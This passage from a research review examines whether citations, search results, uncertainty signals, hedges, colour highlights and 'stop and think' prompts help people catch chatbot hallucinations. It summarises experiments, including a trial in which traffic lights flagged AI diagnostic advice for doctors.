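Some values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers often sounded more plausible than the true ones. Explanations made people agree more with Theta whether it was right or wrong, which mainly shifted response bias. Sources made people agree more when Theta was right and less when it was wrong, which improved sensitivity.

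This is good evidence that sources can help people detect errors, but the effect was small. Chatbots usually explain their answers, so the most realistic comparison is between explanations with and without sources. Adding sources to an explanation reduced agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%.

The experiment also partly supports the worry about false assurance. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, sources raised people's average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Some of that confidence was justified, because the average includes people who had used the sources to reject Theta's answer. But the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 47.1%. Sources may therefore discourage some of the questioning that good prompters are supposed to do.

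Contradictions also helped people spot wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with the contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the other nine. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Even so, most people accepted an answer they could have disproved with the numbers in front of them, which is a reason to test Kim and colleagues' idea of highlighting contradictions.

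### Citations and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations raise trust even when they are irrelevant. In March 2024, 303 people each asked a GPT-4 chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Each citation appeared as a number that showed a web address when someone moved the mouse over it. For some participants, the researchers replaced the relevant addresses with random ones from other people's questions.

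People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised trust about as much as five. In the researchers' statistical model, citations raised trust by 0.39 points, but by only about 0.13 when they were random.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the 0.13-point increase could easily be chance, particularly because the analysis treated the ten ratings from each person as if they came from ten different people. The 0.27-point difference between random and relevant citations is also puzzling, because people could only discover that a citation was random by looking at the address, and they did that for about one answer in ten. Much of the difference may therefore come from chance differences between the groups. A citation that nobody inspects should raise trust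 equally whether it is relevant or random, but this experiment is too noisy to show whether it does.

People who inspected a citation trusted the answer less. Their trust in answers with random citations they had inspected averaged 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations. Inspecting the citation may have lowered their trust, or they may have inspected it because they already doubted the answer. Participants who inspected a random citation did not clearly trust the next few answers less. Similarly, in Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who had resisted a model's false answers were no warier of it later.

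The study measured participants' trust in the answers rather than their ability to detect false ones. Participants chose their own questions, and the researchers did not compare trust in true and false answers, so the results can't show whether citations led anyone to accept a hallucination.

### Search results beside the answer

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed 560 American adults nine answers each: three accurate, three with a minor hallucination and three with a major one. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and the third had to run a search and upload a screenshot of the results.

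| Average accuracy rating, out of 5 | Answer only | Search results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucinations | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucinations | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results helped people recognize both minor and major hallucinations, with a slightly larger effect for major ones. They did not lower the ratings of accurate answers, so people were not simply more suspicious of every answer. Only people who searched for themselves rated accurate answers higher. The gap in ratings between accurate answers and minor hallucinations roughly doubled, from 0.32 to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with people's own searches. Minor hallucinations still scored about 3.4, above the middle of the scale, so on average people still considered them more right than wrong.

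About 91% of the search results contained a correct answer, which made fabricated answers easier to detect. A search for an obscure fact may return nothing or repeat the same error. Nahar and colleagues also cite research by Aslett and colleagues, which found that searching online could make misinformation more believable.

The evidence was already on participants' screens, or the task required them to look for it, so they did not have to decide whether to open a source. Users of a chatbot that puts its sources behind small numbered links do have to decide, so citations may help them less than these results suggest.

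Developers may have little reason to make the evidence so prominent. People in both search groups rated the model lower overall (3.34 and 3.33, compared with 3.55 without search results), probably because they noticed more of its mistakes. Nahar and colleagues suggest that fields such as healthcare and law might require users to run their own searches, a design decision that would still leave the extra work to users.

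### How often people open sources

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened at least one source in 25.8% of the cases where Theta provided them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened at least one every time. In the think-aloud study the rate was 63.8%, but those participants were describing their work to a researcher. Ding and colleagues' participants moved the mouse over a citation for 9.8% of the answers that had one, which showed them only a web address. In the Penn State experiment with a health assistant, nearly half of the participants who were offered a button to check the information clicked it. These rates all come from people taking part in research and may differ in everyday use.

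Opening a source went with better answers, but not dramatically better ones:

| Share of correct final answers | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources provided | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources provided but not opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

People chose whether to open a source, so some of the difference may be due to the kind of people who do. Even those who opened one accepted 63% of Theta's wrong answers. They may have read too quickly, or the three sources may not have settled the question. Getting more people to open sources would therefore help only a limited amount.

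In this experiment, people caught slightly more wrong answers with unopened sources than with no sources. But all the sources were real and relevant. Worse citations might make people less careful while giving little help to those who open them.

Whether citations help overall depends on the balance between these effects. Let o be the share of wrong answers for which people open a source, g the improvement in the share they catch when they do, and l the loss when they see a source but don't open it. Citations then reduce the number of missed errors if

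o × g > (1 − o) × l

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, users did about 17.5 percentage points better when they opened a source than when they had none. If opening the source caused all of that difference, and people open sources for a quarter of wrong answers, citations help overall as long as unread ones lower performance by less than about 6 points. If people open sources for only a tenth of wrong answers, as in Ding and colleagues' study, the limit is about 2 points. The limit is lower still when links don't support the claims they are cited for, because opening them then helps less.

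Opening sources takes time, which is one reason not to do it. Kim and colleagues' participants averaged 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. In Rao and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's deep research agent gave about 41 web addresses per question. At an extra minute each, checking them all would take about 40 minutes, and longer if the supporting passages were deep inside long documents.

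## Whether uncertainty signals and prompts to check help

Few users will check 40 links, but many might check two or three claims if they knew which were most likely to be wrong. An uncertainty signal, such as a phrase, a score or a highlight, is meant to identify those claims. Another approach is to make users stop and think before they accept an answer, without showing them where the errors are.

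### Where uncertainty signals come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating models, treats low probabilities as a sign of higher hallucination risk. This signal takes little extra computation, because the model calculates the probabilities anyway. However, it partly measures wording. A model may put nearly all its probability on one date but split it between "3 March" and "March 3", so that neither version gets a high probability.

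Any user can also prompt the model to say how confident it is. *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could sometimes predict whether their answers were right. But few users seem to ask. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users and found that asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways users checked an answer.

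Software can also ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes two well-known methods. SelfCheckGPT measures how much the answers vary. Semantic entropy first groups answers that mean the same thing, which solves the problem of wording, and then calculates

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose a model gives someone's birthday as "3 March", "March 3", "the third of March", "9 June" and "21 October". The first three answers form one group, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and H is about 1.37. Five different dates would give 2.32, the most doubt possible with five answers, and five identical dates would give 0.

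Now suppose the real birthday is 12 May and the model answers "3 March" all five times. H is 0, just as it is for a model that knows the date. *Semantic Energy* (2025) gives a real example in which five wrong answers with the same meaning had zero entropy. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls these self-consistent errors and counts them only when 15 random samples all match the model's original wrong answer. Claude often made such errors when Yuan and colleagues asked it to recommend agent skills.

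Asking different models the same question can expose an error that only one of them makes, but it costs more and misses errors that the models share.

### How well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Researchers often measure this match with the expected calibration error. They group a model's answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model whose stated confidence is always 90% but whose answers are right 70% of the time has an error of 0.20.

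In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the lowest calibration errors (gaps between a model's confidence and its accuracy) on proof exercises were 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. Most models were overconfident at their highest confidence levels, when users are least likely to check. GPT-5.2 was an exception, with an error of 0.008 at its highest level. Doing well on the exercises did not guarantee good calibration, since Gemini 3 did second best but had an error of 0.27.

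How well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy also depends on the subject. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after they answered. Calibration was better on trivia than on logic, where GPT-5.4 had a calibration error of 0.483 before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error on logic rose from 0.341 to 0.472 after it worked through the problems. Its confidence also became less useful for finding mistakes, as the chance that it gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one fell from about 77% to 70%. A user who asks "how sure are you?" after a long chain of reasoning may therefore get a less reliable reply than one who asks beforehand.

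Newer models do not always state their confidence more reliably. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, where lower is better. In its usual form, stating 50% every time gives a score of 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, worse than models from the previous generation. Larger models did better than smaller ones of the same generation, so people who use a free or fast version may get less reliable confidence estimates.

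Even a strong model can state high confidence in most of its wrong answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence on average and was right about 82% of the time. The published figures imply that about 26 of its 123 answers were wrong when the evidence for them was buried. It stated less than 90% confidence in only five of those 123 answers, four of which were wrong, so a user who checked just those five would have missed about 22 errors. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more and was close to calibrated, though it was mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

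Developers can train models to express uncertainty better. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that rewarded justified confidence and penalised confident errors. Afterwards, most of the model's errors came with low confidence, and its reasoning was no less accurate. The paper suggests that the model already contained information about its uncertainty and only learned to express it. This agrees with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than readers did.

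### Hedged wording

Even an accurate signal is useful only if people respond to it sensibly. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports a September 2023 experiment in which 404 Americans answered eight yes/no medical questions and could use any resource they liked. Most also saw answers from Copilot in Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot, half of which were wrong. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate an error.

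| Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% | 0.8 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% | 1.0 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% | 1.2 |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% | – |

First-person hedges clearly improved overall accuracy, while the smaller gain from impersonal ones could be due to chance. The hedges were random and should only have added noise to people's judgement, so they probably helped by prompting some people to check. People in the first-person group said they had searched the web for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

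Within each group, though, hedges mainly made people more likely to reject an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Among people who saw first-person hedges, this effect was slight, and they told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with or without a hedge (d′ was about 1.3 for both). Impersonal hedges raised accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right. If nine in ten answers are right, as they might be in everyday use, hedges placed at random with those effects would do more harm than good. To be worth using, hedges have to appear mainly on wrong answers. They can also take up time, as people spent about 23 seconds longer on answers with impersonal hedges.

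On questions the AI got wrong, people working without it did best, so hedging reduced over-reliance but didn't eliminate it. The researchers made the AI wrong half the time, which exaggerates the advantage of working without it. People who saw first-person hedges were also less willing to use the system again, so a chatbot that hedges might lose users to one that doesn't.

The exact wording of an uncertainty signal can greatly affect whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", although the last two phrases mean nearly the same thing. All the published rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each phrase was judged only about 25 times, so small differences between phrases could be due to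 chance.

### Confidence labels and percentages

People disagree about what a confidence label or number means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Someone who takes "85% confident" to mean that the answer has been checked will check less than someone who expects a 15% chance of error.

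In the main experiment, 5,151 American adults each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Some screenshots also showed the chatbot's confidence as high or low, using a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about whether sources agreed.

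People rated answers that signalled high confidence as slightly more accurate than those that signalled low confidence (3.77 against 3.62 out of 5). Right answers also scored 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the confidence signal affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. The signal had a similar effect on right and wrong answers, which again looks like a shift in bias. The signals seemed to have less effect on the drug question, where an error could do the most harm.

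When the researchers revealed which answers were wrong, trust fell sharply, and it tended to fall further if the chatbot had shown high confidence. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that signals should lean towards caution. That would reduce false reassurance but put more warnings on correct answers. Signals may matter more than they did in this experiment, because participants only rated a picture and had no decision to make or source to open.

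### Highlights and colour-coded answers

Highlighting can show users which part of an answer is wrong, which a single score for the whole answer can't. *HILL* (2024) presents an early interface, the "Hallucination Identifier for Large Language Models", that marks likely hallucinations in a chatbot's reply. The researchers worked out the design with nine people, surveyed 17 about it and interviewed five. They report that the interface helped users treat answers with more caution, but these groups were too small to show whether it improved detection.

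*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) compared several designs with 104 employees of a technology company. Everyone saw the same answer about Beyoncé's films next to a Wikipedia paragraph that they were to assume was correct. The researchers had written the answer so that about half of it was wrong. For example, it described *Austin Powers in Goldmember* as a documentary.

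Some versions used colours from red to green or numerical scores to show how well each word or phrase matched the paragraph. Two others helped readers trace the answer to its source with numbered references or highlights on the relevant passages. Participants rated each version from 1 to 7. The table leaves out two designs whose results were similar.

| Design | Trust in the model | Ease of judging accuracy |
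|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 2.63 | 4.29 |
| Every phrase coloured | 3.31 | 4.74 |
| Every word coloured | 3.62 | 4.72 |
| Only doubtful words coloured | 3.49 | 4.88 |
| Score for each word | 3.54 | 4.32 |
| Numbered references | 3.40 | 3.81 |
| Highlighted source passages | 3.23 | 3.81 |

Colours made the answer seem easier to judge, while numerical scores made no clear difference. References and highlighted passages raised participants' trust but also made the answer seem harder to judge. Some participants said the extra marks were distracting. This is worrying because people may feel reassured by evidence they struggle to use.

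Higher trust in a half-wrong answer can be reasonable here, because a model that marks its own errors deserves more trust than one that doesn't. The 87 people who had rated the plain answer's accuracy as middling or low trusted the model more once they saw the colours. The 17 who had rated it highly, and so had probably missed errors, trusted it less. Both changes are sensible, but participants always saw the plain version first, so they had longer to study the answer by the time they rated the others. Do and colleagues also assigned the colours by hand and made them all correct, so the study cannot show how people respond when a false statement is green.

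*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to that case, a prompting technique that makes a model highlight the facts from the question that it uses in its reasoning. The technique improved accuracy on more than 22 kinds of task, and the highlights helped people with limited time recognise right answers. But when the model was wrong, the highlights tended to convince people that it was right. A skilled prompter who uses this technique would get fewer errors but might find the remaining ones harder to spot.

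### The traffic-light trial

The strongest evidence that a signal can improve expert decisions comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which Qazi and colleagues posted in June 2026. They randomly assigned 72 doctors with AI training to two groups. All the doctors diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the advice contained a deliberate, clinically significant error. According to the trial's registration, the researchers generated the advice in advance so that differences in prompting skill would not affect it.

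One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and an accuracy rating and traffic light for each piece of advice. To set the light, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 how confident they were in the advice and averaged their answers. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

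Doctors who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group they came from. Planted errors had lowered doctors' scores by 14 points in the same team's earlier trial, though that trial used different doctors and an older model, ChatGPT-4o. The score covers all six cases, so if the signals made no difference when the advice was sound, they raised scores by about 15 points when it was flawed.

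The interval is wide, and the true benefit could be very small. The trial also tested the accuracy figure and the light together, so either one might explain the result. The light may have helped because it was right, or because any coloured warning makes doctors read more slowly. A third group with randomly coloured lights would help separate these two explanations.

The average score also doesn't show what happens when the light is wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors catch half of the errors without a light. With one, they catch 80% of the errors marked red but only 40% of the rest, because they relax when the light isn't red. If the light is red for 80% of the errors, they catch 72% overall. If it is red for only 20%, they catch 48%, slightly fewer than without a light. The concern is realistic because confident signals made wrong answers more believable in the studies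 by Warren and Nguyen and their colleagues.

The trial's errors may have been easier for the light to detect than natural ones, because the researchers planted them and the three models were rating mistakes they had not made. In ordinary use, GPT-5.1 would be rating its own hallucinations, and the other two models might share some of them. The rule for green gives some protection, since any doubt from a single model prevents a green light, but all three models can still rate the same false statement as certain.

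A light can also be red when the advice is right. If a light turned red for 80% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice, and half of the advice were wrong, as in the trial, about nine in ten red lights would be justified. If only a tenth of the advice were wrong, more than half would be false alarms. Doctors might then learn to ignore red lights, which a single 75-minute session would not show.

### Features that make users stop and think

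Some features don't need an estimate of where the errors are. They may prompt users to give their own answer first, delay the AI's answer, or prompt users to say why it might be wrong. Researchers call these features cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) summarises an influential study by Buçinca and colleagues, in which asking people to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. However, people tended to dislike the features that worked best. Other attempts have failed, including an experiment cited in *AI Watchdog* (2026) in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.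 None of the three forcing features tested reduced the influence of the AI's recommendations, and this was particularly true for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. These people may need the most help, but they can pause when a feature requires it and still not think about the recommendation.

Users who answer a question themselves before seeing the AI's answer have something to compare it with, and a disagreement may alert them to an error. But answering first might also make people stick to their own mistakes. It is weak protection against a persuasive chatbot, since everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments answered first and many still gave up correct answers. The experiments had no group that saw the model's answer first, so they cannot show how much answering first helped or harmed.

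Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing or illogical step, which carried over into the draft. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind steps in the plan, another answered questions about what would happen if an important step changed, a third answered both kinds, and a fourth got no questions.

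People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who considered changes accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed reliably from the group without questions. The questions did not clearly make people reject good work either. If anything, the group without questions rejected it most often.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In it, the assumptions questions roughly halved the odds of an accurate judgement compared with no questions (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). But accuracy was also higher on the flawed tasks in this analysis, while in the raw results it was lower. These two reversals suggest that the analysis may have counted inaccurate judgements as accurate. If so, it would be evidence that the assumptions questions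 helped, but until someone resolves the discrepancy, the study is weak evidence either way.

Participants rated the combination of both kinds of question as most helpful, although it did not clearly improve their judgement. People who were more familiar with generative AI were less likely to change their assessment of a draft after the questions. They may have judged the draft well the first time or been more reluctant to change their minds, so this result doesn't show that experience makes people worse at finding errors.

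The questions did not noticeably increase the overall mental effort people reported, but pausing takes time. A 30-second pause on each of 40 answers would take 20 minutes, and if two of the answers were wrong, users would spend 19 of those minutes on correct ones. A chatbot could save time by pausing only when an uncertainty signal was high, but users would then get no pause before the confident errors they are most likely to miss.

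What users do during the pause also matters. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A pause is unlikely to help users who have no quick way to check the answer, but it might help to ask them a question that directs them to a particular page or calculation.
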